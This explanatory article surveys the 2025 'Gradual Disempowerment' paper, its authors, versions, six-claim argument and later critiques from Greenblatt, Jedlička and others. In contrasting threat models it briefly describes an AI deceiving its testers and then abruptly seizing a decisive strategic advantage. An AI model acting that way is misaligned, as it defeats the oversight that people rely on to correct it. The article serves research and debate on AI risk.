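# The 2025 Gradual Disempowerment Argument and Its Claims About Aligned AI

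## What the paper is and the terms it uses

Gradual disempowerment is a slow, lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence takes over the roles people play in them. Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues made the case for taking it seriously in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argued that economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well in large part because they need people to run. If machines come to do the work and the thinking better or more cheaply, that reason disappears. The researchers believe the loss could become permanent and could end in human extinction.

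"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that humans could be disempowered even if every AI system did what its designers intended. Most technical work on AI safety tries to make AI systems behave this way, so if the paper is right, that work could succeed completely and a catastrophe would still be possible.

### Authors and versions

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud wrote the paper. In 2025 Kulveit worked at Charles University in Prague, in a research group on the alignment of complex systems, and Douglas worked at Telic Research, a small organisation. Ammann was at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative research for the British government. Turan was at the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit, and at the forecasting platform Metaculus. Krueger was at the University of Montreal and its AI institute, Mila. Duvenaud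 was a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto and had earlier led a team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

The long version, "Gradual Disempowerment: Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development", appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 28 January 2025. A website and a forum post followed two days later, and the post drew long objections from other people who work on AI risk. A shorter version, "Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment", came out in July 2025 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences.

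The new title is blunter than the old one because the paper appeared in ICML's track for position papers, which required titles to begin with the word "Position:" and to state the paper's position. The change is not a sign of growing confidence. The track also limited papers to eight pages, which forced a cut in length, and required a section in the main body called "Alternative Views" that answers at least one serious opposing position. The long version has no section with that name. It addresses objections as they arise, for instance that technological change has usually made people better off, or that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it.

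Submissions to ICML were due by 30 January 2025, the day the website went up. The two versions therefore date from about the same time, and the second is not a considered reply to six months of criticism, apart from any revisions made after peer review. Acceptance is also weak evidence for the conclusion, because ICML asked its reviewers to judge whether a position deserved a wider hearing in the field, regardless of whether they agreed with it.

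The claims barely changed between the website and *Position*. The paper's lay summary repeats the website's executive summary almost word for word, including the admission that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process and the statement that methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient". But *Position* drops one condition. According to the website, AI will follow bad incentives more effectively "to the extent that" societal systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. The abstract of *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents these faults as already there, with AI systems that "may amplify existing misalignments". This makes the claim slightly stronger but not very controversial, since hardly anybody thinks that present economies or states serve people perfectly.

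Four of the six (Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit) also organised a workshop at ICML that July on what a stable civilisation might look like after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The machine-learning researcher Schaeffer (2025) published his notes on the workshop as *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. General news outlets had picked up the idea of gradual disempowerment by October 2026. On 19 October, CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which reported researchers' view that the time to prepare is now.

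### How it differs from misuse and sudden takeover

"Gradual Disempowerment" contrasts its scenario with two other dangers, which had been the main focus of discussion about large-scale AI risk. The first is deliberate misuse, in which a person or group uses AI to do harm, such as mounting a cyberattack or designing a new biological weapon. The AI may work exactly as its user wishes.

The other is sudden takeover, in which an AI system has goals its makers did not want. It may behave well for a while, deceiving the people who test it, and then act abruptly to gain what the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can stop it afterwards. This worry motivates much of the technical research on keeping AI systems honest, as well as the rules and norms for testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

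Both dangers give defenders something to look for, either a culprit or a machine that works against its instructions. Gradual disempowerment can happen without either. A firm might replace its bookkeepers with software because the software costs less, and a ministry might let a model draft its regulations because the drafts come back in minutes. Each decision is lawful and may well be sensible for whoever makes it, and an inspector who examined each AI system separately might find nothing wrong. The paper's scenario requires no sudden jump in what AI can do and no coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power.

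*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, makes the same distinction: people may lose control even if efforts to stop AI systems from scheming or seeking power succeed. It also acknowledges disagreement about how serious the problem is and how it relates to other worries about alignment.

In practice the distinction is less clear, because a slow loss of influence could end in a sudden takeover. A country that has handed its banks, media and army to automated systems would be an easier target for a hostile AI or an ambitious general. People who doubt that a slow loss of influence would be catastrophic by itself can still worry about it for that reason. But the paper's distinctive claim, and the one in dispute, is that catastrophe could happen without a takeover.

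"Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges several predecessors. In 2019, Paul Christiano described a slow failure in which society gets better at pursuing what it can measure and loses control over what it cares about. Andrew Critch wrote with Krueger (2020) and with Stuart Russell (2023) about dangers that arise among many people and many AI systems. In 2024, Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished "accumulative" from "decisive" AI catastrophes. The 2025 paper mainly adds an explanation of why a slow decline might be hard to correct: people would have to correct it using influence they have partly because other people, firms and governments need them.

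### The vocabulary

A *societal system* is a large structure, such as an economy, a culture or a state, that people act through and that shapes their lives. A city's housing market is a small example. Tenants act through it by signing leases, and the rents on thousands of leases determine which streets each tenant can afford. No one designed the market or is in charge of it. Kulveit and colleagues focus on the economy, culture and states, and mention research and law as areas where a similar argument would apply.

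AI researchers usually use *alignment* to describe machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses it more broadly to mean the degree to which a system, whether an AI or a societal system, satisfies what humans want. A housing market in which most people can find a decent home near their work is better aligned than one full of empty investment flats. Since alignment is a matter of degree, the paper can call today's systems "fairly aligned" and also note that states have seized property, revoked rights and carried out genocide. It describes existing alignment as "neither automatic nor inherent".

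The definition is imprecise. Landlords and tenants want different rents, so "what humans want" depends on an unstated decision about whose wants count and how to combine them. One can also satisfy people by changing what they want, as advertisers try to do. And the definition gives no number for "fairly". These problems don't refute the argument, but they mean two people can agree on all the facts about a society and still disagree about how well aligned it is.

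*Intent alignment* is the narrower property that AI developers mostly aim for. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its designer or operator intends. If the tenant asks an AI assistant to find the cheapest suitable flat and it honestly tries to, it is intent-aligned. So is the landlord's assistant if it honestly tries to find the highest rent the tenant will pay. Both assistants can be intent-aligned without together producing a good housing market. "Gradual Disempowerment" is about the problem that arises from this gap between the parts and the whole.

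Keeping an AI system aligned and under human direction can also be a competitive disadvantage, usually called the *alignment tax*. For example, a delivery company whose software must wait for a person to approve every route change will lose some business to a rival whose software does not wait. In his notes on a workshop talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Schaeffer lists two types of alignment tax. The first falls on development and deployment, which may go slower or cost more. The second comes from the values themselves, as when a company that refuses to lie to its customers gives up whatever lying would have earned, however good its technology is.

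The paper's two most important terms are *explicit alignment* and *implicit alignment*. Explicit alignment is deliberate human steering of a societal system, such as by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment is the tendency of a societal system to serve people because it cannot run without their labour and thought.

An office coffee machine illustrates the difference. The firm provides coffee partly because its staff work better when they are awake. The growers, shippers and roasters who supply it don't have to care about these particular employees, and no one held a vote on it. Now suppose that software takes over all the work of the office. The firm needs electricity and cooling, but it no longer has its own reason to buy coffee. The former employees may like coffee as much as ever, and they can keep drinking it if they have savings or a government that pays them an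 income. But their supply now depends on what they own and what they can get by voting.

Explicit and implicit alignment depend on each other. A strike is a deliberate act, but it hurts the employer only because the employer needs the strikers. How far this dependence goes is less clear, because the wording varies. The introduction lists explicit steering and implicit reliance as two ways in which societal systems stay aligned. The lay summary of *Position* makes the stronger claim that the alignment has been stable "only because of the necessity of human participation". If that is right, voting and law have very little force of their own. The stronger claim is also much easier to refute, since one well-documented case of a government that kept serving people it did not need would count heavily against it, while the weaker claim could still be true despite many such cases.

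*Disempowerment* comes in two degrees. Under *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. An example is a grocer who sells the shop to a supermarket chain and retires in comfort, with no further say in what the town eats. Under *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. The grocer would be in that position if the money ran out, food became unaffordable, and no court or councillor would listen to a complaint. Many people would accept relative disempowerment, some of them gladly, but *Gradual Disempowerment* warns about where it may lead, describing disempowered humans as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" and arguing that enough disempowerment may make even survival impossible.

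That is why they use the term *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. This differs from *power concentration*, in which a few humans end up in control rather than none. The two outcomes could feel alike to people without power. Critics have asked why the few who own the machines would lose control of them along with everybody else.

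### What could count as evidence

"Gradual Disempowerment" is a conceptual argument and contains no new data. Its chart of wages is a simplified illustration, so the shape of the curve is not evidence of what wages will do. The paper also concedes that the importance of implicit alignment is hard to see "because we have never seen its absence". Every economy and every state so far has needed people, so collecting more data would not currently remove this difficulty.

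The argument as a whole therefore can't be tested directly, but its parts can. Logic alone can show whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Economists can model wages and ownership under stated assumptions about machines, and historians can study states that came to need their soldiers or workers more, or less, than before. Statistics on oil-rich countries provide evidence about how governments act when their money doesn't come from their citizens, and field experiments on taxation can provide better evidence of cause and effect than such comparisons usually do. Laboratory experiments with language models provide evidence about culture. Data on deployed AI can show how much of the replacement has already happened. Expert estimates cover the final step, from lost influence to extinction or permanent loss, for which there is the least other evidence. These estimates deserve the least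 weight because nobody has a track record of forecasting anything like it.

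## The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues break their argument into six claims, most of which depend on an earlier one. A hypothetical small city can illustrate how the claims connect. Its largest employer is a bank, where two thousand people assess loan applications and answer customers' questions.

The argument starts from the claim that societal systems are fairly well aligned with human interests, but not inherently so. A city's bank, for example, lends to most people who can repay, and its salaries keep the city's shops open. But the bank did not set out to look after the city, and under other conditions it might stop doing so.

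The next claim is that explicit and implicit alignment keep things going this well. Customers can move their money, and voters can demand stricter regulation. The bank also needs two thousand people who can read, stay healthy and get to work on time, so it has its own reasons to pay them properly and support the city's schools and buses.

If software then takes over most of the work, the bank no longer has a business reason to care about the buses. Its former staff also lose some of their deliberate influence, since they cannot strike and have less money to move to a rival. The argument's central claim is that a system becomes harder for people to steer, by either route, when it relies less on human labour and thought. This depends on the claim about implicit alignment, because if the bank's need for staff never did much for the city, the city loses little when that need ends.

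Separately, AI may follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do, even if nobody loses a job. For example, a bank can profit from expensive loans to people who will struggle for years but keep paying. Human loan officers exploit this unevenly, because some of them dislike doing it and none can predict very well who will keep paying. Software could find those customers much more reliably while doing exactly what the management wants.

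Problems in one system then spread to the others. The bank can use its higher profits to hire more lobbyists and buy more advertising, and a friendlier regulator lets it earn still more. Kulveit and colleagues describe similar effects running in several directions between the economy, politics and culture. They claim that if all three get worse together, people would probably end up disempowered, perhaps too severely to survive.

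This last claim is that disempowerment is likely *if* societal systems become increasingly misaligned. The earlier claims are only that systems "might drift" from what people want and that misalignment in one "can aggravate" misalignment in others. Someone could accept all six claims and still think disempowerment improbable. The claims are consistent with the "substantial risk" that the researchers warn of in their summary, but they don't support a stronger conclusion.

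### Which claims the conclusion needs

Some of the claims describe the present or the past, so evidence can bear on them now, while others are predictions. The argument also depends on some of the claims more than others.

| Claim | Kind of claim | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Societal systems are fairly aligned, but not inherently | Empirical, with a value judgement in "fairly" | People have little influence left to lose, and the problem is already here |
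| 2. Deliberate steering and reliance on people keep them aligned | Empirical, about causes | If reliance did little, replacing people changes little |
| 3. Replacing people weakens both | Conditional prediction | The argument fails |
| 4. AI follows existing bad incentives more effectively | Prediction based on present faults | The decline is slower, but the argument survives |
| 5. Misalignment spreads between systems | Empirical for today's influence, a prediction for tomorrow's | A healthy system could repair a failing one |
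| 6. Growing misalignment ends in disempowerment and catastrophe | Prediction | The decline stops somewhere short of catastrophe |

The conclusion also needs two premises that are not on the list. One is that the replacement will happen. The claim about replacement is conditional, so a forecast also has to assume that AI will become the better or cheaper choice in almost every role and that organisations will adopt it. Kulveit and colleagues say this in their summary and add that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". How far that holds depends on how strong the competition is. A restaurant chain that keeps its human cooks may go bankrupt, but a country is unlikely to disappear because it keeps its human judges.

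The other missing premise is that the loss of influence is permanent. The loss is an existential catastrophe only if people cannot reverse it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that disempowerment becomes permanent only after AI systems take over consequential authority, human agency erodes, and then the realistic means of restoring it disappear. Delegation alone isn't enough, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the machines, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

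One can reply, using the original six claims, that people regain lost influence by voting, striking and going to court, and that replacing people with AI weakens these powers. This reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on a single claim to explain both why people lose influence and why they cannot regain it.

Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that each link in such a chain needs its own argument, and that evidence for one link does not automatically support the rest. Someone who gave each of four contested steps a 70% chance, assuming each time that the earlier steps had already happened, would give the whole chain only a 24% chance. The numbers are arbitrary, and 24% would still be alarming, but a person who finds every step fairly convincing can easily overestimate how likely the conclusion is. The calculation also covers only one path, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that other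 paths could lead to the same outcome.

### Why one system might not repair another

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a system that still works would make up for one that doesn't. For example, if AI ruins wages, the state could tax the AI companies and pay everybody an income, but they doubt that it would.

The influence one system has on another does not depend on whether it serves human values. Money buys political influence whether its owner earned it by helping people or by harming them. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of the tobacco industry, which spent profits from a deadly product on shaping laws and public opinion. The example is slightly awkward for the argument, because many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned most of the advertising, and smoking fell. However, this took decades, and the doctors, voters and officials who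 achieved it had influence of their own. Tobacco is good evidence that harmful influence can spread from the economy into politics, but not that it prevails in the end.

The same incentives also act on all the systems at once. If software is cheaper than clerks at a bank, it is also cheaper than clerks at the bank's regulator, and a newspaper that might expose both has the same reason to replace its reporters. People normally rely on one institution to correct another when it fails, as when a court overrules a ministry. This works less well if a single cause weakens all of them at the same time.

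Finally, fixing one system may shift the burden to another. Redistribution is the clearest example. In the invented country below, the state taxes wages and profits at 25% before and after AI takes over most work. Amounts are in billions of crowns a year. Household income excludes dividends, which go mainly to a small group of owners.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 320 | 80 |
| Profits | 80 | 1,520 |
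| Tax on wages | 80 | 20 |
| Tax on profits | 20 | 380 |
| Share of state revenue from wages | 80% | 5% |
| Households' take-home wages | 240 | 60 |
| State payments to households | 40 | 300 |
| Share of household income from the state | 14% | 83% |

The economy has quadrupled and the state has been generous, so households are 29% better off. By most ordinary standards, the policy has worked.

Suppose everyone with a job stops working for a month. Before the change, the state loses about 80% of that month's revenue, and probably more, since the companies cannot make much profit without their workers. After it, the state loses about 5%. If the state instead stops its payments to households for a month, they lose 14% of that month's income before the change and 83% after it. The state and the households used to depend on each other, and the state had more to lose. After the change, the households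 depend on the state far more than it depends on them.

The policy turns the economic problem into a political one. Households used to get most of their money from employers who needed their work, but now get it from a government that could manage without them. That government has to worry more about the companies that pay 95% of its taxes. Households' income therefore depends on how firmly voters can hold the government to its promises, and if the rest of the argument is right, their ability to do that is weakening too.

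The figures show who could hurt whom, but not whether they would. A government might keep up the payments out of conviction or because it fears losing the next election.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough critical notes, proposes a way to avoid this dependence. The state would use taxes on AI to give everyone a one-time sum, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. In the invented country, after-tax profits are 1,140 billion crowns. If the companies paid out all their profits as dividends, households would need to own about 26% of the companies to receive the same 300 billion. No government would have to approve the payments each year.

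Kulveit objected, in the discussion under the notes, that property rights also depend on a state to enforce them, and that more would therefore depend on the state than does now. His critic asked why, since property already depends completely on the state. Another participant defended Kulveit, saying that people who lose their savings but can still work will not starve, whereas pensioners who lose their pensions might. This is a good answer, but the proposal would still be of some use. A government can trim a payment in an annual budget without attracting much notice, but everyone would notice if it seized a quarter of the stock market, and they might still have time to object.

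### Does the conclusion follow?

The claim that participation kept these systems aligned does not imply that they will go wrong without it. That conclusion follows only if participation was the only safeguard, or if the remaining safeguards are too weak to keep the systems aligned. The obvious candidates for other safeguards are law, habit and ownership.

The way societies treat people who don't work is somewhat encouraging. Rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners and on severely disabled people who will never hold a job, which would be hard to explain if only usefulness counted. But pensioners vote, many have working children, and most workers expect to be old one day. The security of people who don't work may therefore still depend on workers being useful. No society has stopped needing workers, so nobody can tell by observation which explanation is right.

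Law has a similar weakness. It restrains a government when judges rule against ministers and when officials and police officers carry out the rulings, and AI might replace many of these people. The constitution would be unchanged, but fewer people would be in a position to refuse an illegal order. Developers could perhaps build the AI to refuse such orders as well, which is one reason so much of the dispute is about whom the AI serves.

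On habit, Kulveit offered his critic the example of the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the name of His Majesty. It descends from customs offices that began around the 13th century, when the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the proceeds. Today he has very little say in either. Humans might likewise remain the nominal owners of an economy they no longer direct. Another participant replied that the English monarchy did not lose its powers quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The tax authority illustrates well how a title can outlive the power that went with it, but it is poor evidence that power can slip away without a fight.

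The biggest difficulty for the final claim is ownership. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that the end of wages does not by itself give money to machines. If AI systems earn nothing, the income goes to the people who own them. Power would then probably become concentrated among those owners, unless they lost control as well. The main dispute between the paper and its critics is whether aligned AI would prevent the owners from losing control.

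The argument therefore supports a fairly modest conclusion. If people's usefulness has been one of the main things keeping economies and governments responsive to them, then losing it makes that responsiveness less secure, perhaps much less. Whether economies and governments would probably stop being responsive is an empirical question that depends on what else keeps them responsive and how strongly.

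### Why people might notice and still not stop it

People in the invented city would notice that the bank had dismissed two thousand of them, but noticing wouldn't give them the means to fix the problem. A rival bank that kept its staff would have higher costs. The city council could complain, but it would worry that the bank might move its headquarters elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that AI could give states an unprecedented hold over what people believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise.

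*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that a slow process gives plenty of warning. People would understand the problem better as it developed, and could use AI to help them respond. If everyone were about to lose everything, everyone would have a powerful reason to act. Only a few countries and companies lead AI development, and their leaders deal with each other repeatedly. Rivals in that position can often sustain cooperation, because anyone who cheats can expect retaliation.

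In the same notes, the critic also tries to argue the other side. Hundreds of people might have to agree, including senior company staff, officials and owners. If they didn't expect to die, they would have weaker selfish reasons for stopping, and they might come to believe things that justified carrying on. Old grievances could block deals that would benefit both sides, as they do in many present conflicts. Verification would also be hard. To check that a rival's AI would honour an agreement, a country might need its own AI to inspect the rival's code and training data, and the rival would refuse because it couldn't check the inspecting AI. The critic found this case more convincing than expected but still thought changes on such a scale were unlikely.

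Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, argues that visible crises draw governments' attention away from slow ones. Analysts who could have studied long-term risks leave or move to emergency work, and eventually nobody in the institution has the skill or standing to challenge what the AI recommends. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years if nobody acts, and within 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. The finding that safeguards only delay the loss depends on the model's assumptions, so it is weak evidence of what real governments would do. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though the problem was slow and invisible to the public. That was a much easier case, however, since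 it mostly required a small number of manufacturers to change their products.

### Unrest and the "social singularity"

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI progress continues undisturbed while institutions decay around it. Jedlička, who works at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, published the critique in August 2026. He mainly criticizes the 2025 paper and Kasirzadeh's work on accumulative risk. In his view, both include only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people as onlookers.

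Jedlička thinks people would fight back, because they have done so before. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI, and a few protesters have gone on hunger strike. Many workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and radicals who want to stop it.

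He calls the possible result a *social singularity*, an upheaval that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. A technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold at which AI progress becomes explosive, and the upheaval could come long before it. When depositors fear that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and make it fail. By contrast, if enough people believed that AI was about to take over, they might prevent it.

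Part of Jedlička's critique is misdirected. His most explicit example of assuming undisturbed progress, a model with "no external disruptions", comes from other researchers, Ishizaki and Sugiyama. The 2025 argument is conditional on AI replacing people, so it would not apply if a revolt or a ban prevented that. Kulveit and colleagues do predict that decision-makers "will soon face pressures" to reduce human involvement, but that prediction could be correct even if some decision-makers resisted the pressures.

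"Gradual Disempowerment" also describes the stabilising feedback that Jedlička finds missing. It notes that even the worst societies of the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. It warns that AI could remove this limit. An uprising, for example, has a better chance when soldiers may refuse to shoot. Resistance could therefore change the outcome while people's work is still valuable, but would be much less likely to succeed later. Even early resistance may fail, as the Luddites' did.

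Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual pattern for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. But he rejects the idea that the decline would be smooth and much the same everywhere.

The paper has less of an answer to that last point. The European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions, and AI is already developing and spreading at different speeds in each. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global, so their argument depends on competition forcing the slower countries to follow the faster ones. Competition might do this, because a country with a less productive economy and a slower army would be in a weak position. But some countries might accept being poorer, and some have allies or nuclear weapons that would protect them. If people kept real influence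 in even one large region, the loss would not be global, and that region could help people elsewhere regain their influence.

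## Why the authors say aligned AI is not enough

Kulveit and colleagues' most disputed claim is that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient". They argue that society as a whole could drift away from what people want while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

Taken literally, "not sufficient" is a weak claim. It is true if there is one realistic future in which every AI system does what its designer intended and people still lose their influence. It doesn't imply that alignment is useless or that such a future is likely. But the paper also warns of a "substantial risk", which requires a fair chance that people who own obedient and very capable machines would fail to protect themselves with them. Critics mainly ask why they would fail.

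### Aligned with whom?

"Designers' intentions" could mean several things, and the paper's definition of alignment doesn't narrow them down much because it covers what humans want "individually or collectively". The earlier bank example shows why this ambiguity matters.

Suppose a bank customer has her own AI assistant, aligned with her as a person. It reads the bank's loan offer, tells her the loan would take nine years to pay off, and finds a cheaper one. AI researchers often call this *single-single alignment*, meaning that one AI system serves one human.

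The bank's lending software is aligned with the bank as an institution. It selects borrowers who will struggle but keep paying, though perhaps no one at the bank particularly wants this. The lending policy results from shareholders wanting a return and managers wanting to meet their targets.

An AI system aligned with humanity would have to weigh the interests of the customer, the shareholders and everybody else, and would presumably not offer the loan. Nobody knows how to specify such a system, because people disagree about what those interests are and how much each should count.

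If "aligned" means aligned with humanity, the paper's claim that aligned AI is not enough is close to false by definition, since humanity presumably doesn't want to be disempowered. In the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit agreed that AI that carried out the considered wishes of all humanity would solve the problem. He was using "aligned" in a more ordinary sense, to mean that an AI system does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything terrible.

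The claim is most plausible for institutions. An AI system that faithfully serves a bank will be about as good for the public as the bank is, and its effects will get worse if the bank does. Even the paper's best-known critic on this point agrees that people would be in trouble if every AI system served only some organisation's mission.

The gradual disempowerment argument is hardest to make when AI is aligned with individual people. If everyone had an assistant that was loyal to them and as capable as any AI that an institution such as a bank could buy, it would be much less obvious how people could end up with no influence.

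### Why obedient systems might still go wrong together

The paper describes a future in which most AI works for firms and states, where it hires staff, chooses suppliers, drafts laws and helps run the police. The people now in these jobs can refuse an order or quietly lose a file. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems would not challenge authority out of personal conviction if their owners controlled them successfully. This makes them attractive to governments, and it means that better intent alignment could make a bad institution worse, because AI would replace people who sometimes resisted.

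A company might keep people in charge of important decisions, but this would put it at a disadvantage, known as an alignment tax. Gradual Disempowerment expects that disadvantage to grow as AI systems get better and faster at investing, buying and planning. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud argued that the pressure to replace people would arise even in a civilisation where everyone loved humans and wanted them to have power. He said that once machines are clearly better surgeons, a hospital that lets a human operate is risking the patient's life, and compared this to letting a child do the surgery on "Take Your Kid to Work Day".

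Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could supervise AI systems that do the work for them, because the systems would do too much, too fast, and in ways too complex for people to follow. A manager who had to approve 5,000 decisions in an eight-hour day would have less than six seconds for each. She could ask another AI system to check them, but then she would be supervising that system instead.

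This reason is weaker than it looks because the argument assumes that the AI is aligned. People check each other's work mostly because the other person might be careless or dishonest. If the manager can trust the software to do what she wants, she doesn't need to read all 5,000 decisions. She may still not know what her own instructions are leading to, but an honest system could tell her if she asked.

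The paper's last reason is that culture "not only reflects human preferences but actively shapes them". An assistant may give people exactly what they ask for, but what they ask for increasingly depends on what assistants, feeds and artificial companions have been giving them. In the interview, Duvenaud used clickbait as an example. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and its makers know what they are making, but any maker who switches to long educational videos loses viewers. Even if every maker had a perfectly aligned AI assistant, the market would still reward clickbait.

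Of these reasons, competition matters most. Without it, a bank could keep its human loan officers, a hospital could wait for a second opinion, and a video maker could stop making clickbait. The dispute with the critics is therefore largely about how far people would fall behind their competitors if they stayed in control.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised the best-known objection in a comment on the forum post announcing the paper. He doubted that this kind of failure was plausible if developers could align each AI system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. He admitted he hadn't read the paper in detail. When another participant complained that readers were giving the comment too much credit, Greenblatt agreed and downvoted it himself. Duvenaud disagreed with both of them and wrote that Greenblatt had raised "an obvious objection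 that we didn't directly address in the paper".

The objection starts from the fact that people already own nearly everything and hold every public office. Suppose they get AI systems that honestly represent their interests. Since AI labour is cheap, each of them can have better representation than any billionaire now gets from lawyers and bankers. A shareholder about to vote on a new way of running a company can ask her AI what will happen. If it says that shareholders will lose control of the company within ten years, she will vote against it. A president will want to ask a similar question about the army.

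This only requires people with power to want to keep it, which they usually do. They don't have to be generous or even cooperate. Greenblatt also relies on what Paul Christiano has called the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that if an AI system that didn't care about people had a way to gain wealth and influence, an equally capable system that worked for people could copy it. People should then expect to keep roughly their initial share of resources, as long as they save and invest as much of it as others do.

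Christiano gives an example in which humans have 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI has 1%. If the AI spends all of its resources on influencing the future and the humans spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI gets nearly 10% of the influence. That loss is real, but it happens once and leaves the humans with just over 90%.

Greenblatt concludes only that *some* humans would stay in control. He worries a good deal about small groups using AI to seize power, which would be bad for everyone else. But *Gradual Disempowerment* claims that humans in general could lose control, and he doesn't see how this would happen if the AI systems were really aligned with someone.

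Another critic in the same discussion listed three conditions that would make complete disempowerment unlikely. AI systems would have to be honest enough that their makers could prevent serious deception if they wanted to. No powerful society could give AI systems strong property rights before people were confident that the systems shared human values. Leaders also could not face the prospect of a world war they thought worth the risk. One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment seemed possible even if none of these conditions failed completely, but expected the limit on AI rights to fail first. That would matter a great deal to Greenblatt's argument, which assumes that humans own the capital, because some of the shareholders asking for advice would then be AI systems.

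*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes the objection further by asking why handing decisions to AI should count as a loss. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If aligned AI is better at getting them what they want, handing over decisions could increase their effective control, and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. Someone who hires a good lawyer lets the lawyer word the contract and gets more of what she wanted from it. The argument seems right as long as she can dismiss the lawyer. It is less reassuring if every court, bank and government office deals only with lawyers, and hers is the only one who will explain what they are doing.

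Kulveit and colleagues also include representatives of this kind in their list of remedies. These AI "delegates" would advocate for people and keep up with the competition better than people can. Kulveit's group and Greenblatt disagree about how much such delegates could achieve.

### Would good advice be enough?

In his first reply, Duvenaud conceded that there was "a chance that solving alignment with designers' intentions might be sufficient", although the paper's summary states without qualification that it is not. He also said the paper's main argument was that a long period of technological unemployment, "without breakthroughs in alignment and cooperation", would make civilisation serve people worse and worse. This thesis is narrower because it doesn't assume that anyone has solved alignment.

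Duvenaud's remaining worry was about traps, such as arms races, in which everyone does what is best for themselves, given what the others are doing, and everyone ends up worse off. Good advisers would see the trap coming, but getting out of it takes an agreement. The parties have to negotiate it, check that the others are complying, and give up whatever they would have gained by cheating. Duvenaud thinks people might be fine if this turns out to be easy, but if it is hard, they might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

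In a later comment, Duvenaud said that this depended on an empirical question, whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He imagined a group of local governments in an arms race, each with a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might settle it in an afternoon, or they might compete to be the first to make a threat they couldn't take back. The governments with weaker diplomats might also refuse any complicated agreement to share power, suspecting it would ruin them in some way they couldn't see. He said he wasn't certain which would happen.

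He was more hopeful in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he called aligned advisers "the biggest reason for hope". They could warn people about what was coming, help them choose what to read and believe, and help them "tame" their governments. But he gave two reasons why this might not be enough, and the first was again coordination. He said people could see the First World War coming, and their efforts to prevent it helped cause it. Companies also become more bureaucratic every year, even though their employees can see it happening.

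Bureaucracy is a better example than the First World War. Part of the trouble in 1914 was that governments badly misjudged what other governments would do, and excellent advisers would presumably have helped with that. Hardly anyone is deceived about bureaucracy. It grows because each new form or committee solves a small problem for somebody, and nobody is responsible for how much bureaucracy there is in total.

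Advice also helps only if people want it. Another participant in the forum discussion pointed out that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists, who would have told him that price controls would be bad for Venezuela. He either didn't ask, didn't listen, or wanted something else. An AI adviser might not have changed this. Leaders often ask how to avoid embarrassment, and an obedient assistant will help them do that too.

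One could reply that people who ignore good advice will lose influence to people who take it, so humans as a whole will keep control. That works for investment, but less well for agreements that need nearly everyone to take part. If half the governments in an arms race let their AI systems negotiate a treaty and the other half dismiss the idea, the race will continue.

People want things that conflict, such as to be well informed and not to have their beliefs questioned. An assistant that respects either wish can reasonably be called aligned, but the choice between them may affect users very differently. Kulveit thinks this problem has no good answer yet. He argues that if a set of wants is inconsistent enough, a powerful system that starts from it could produce almost any outcome, including a very bad one. Training AI systems to favour people's more considered wishes would probably help,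 but developers would then be deciding what other people really want.

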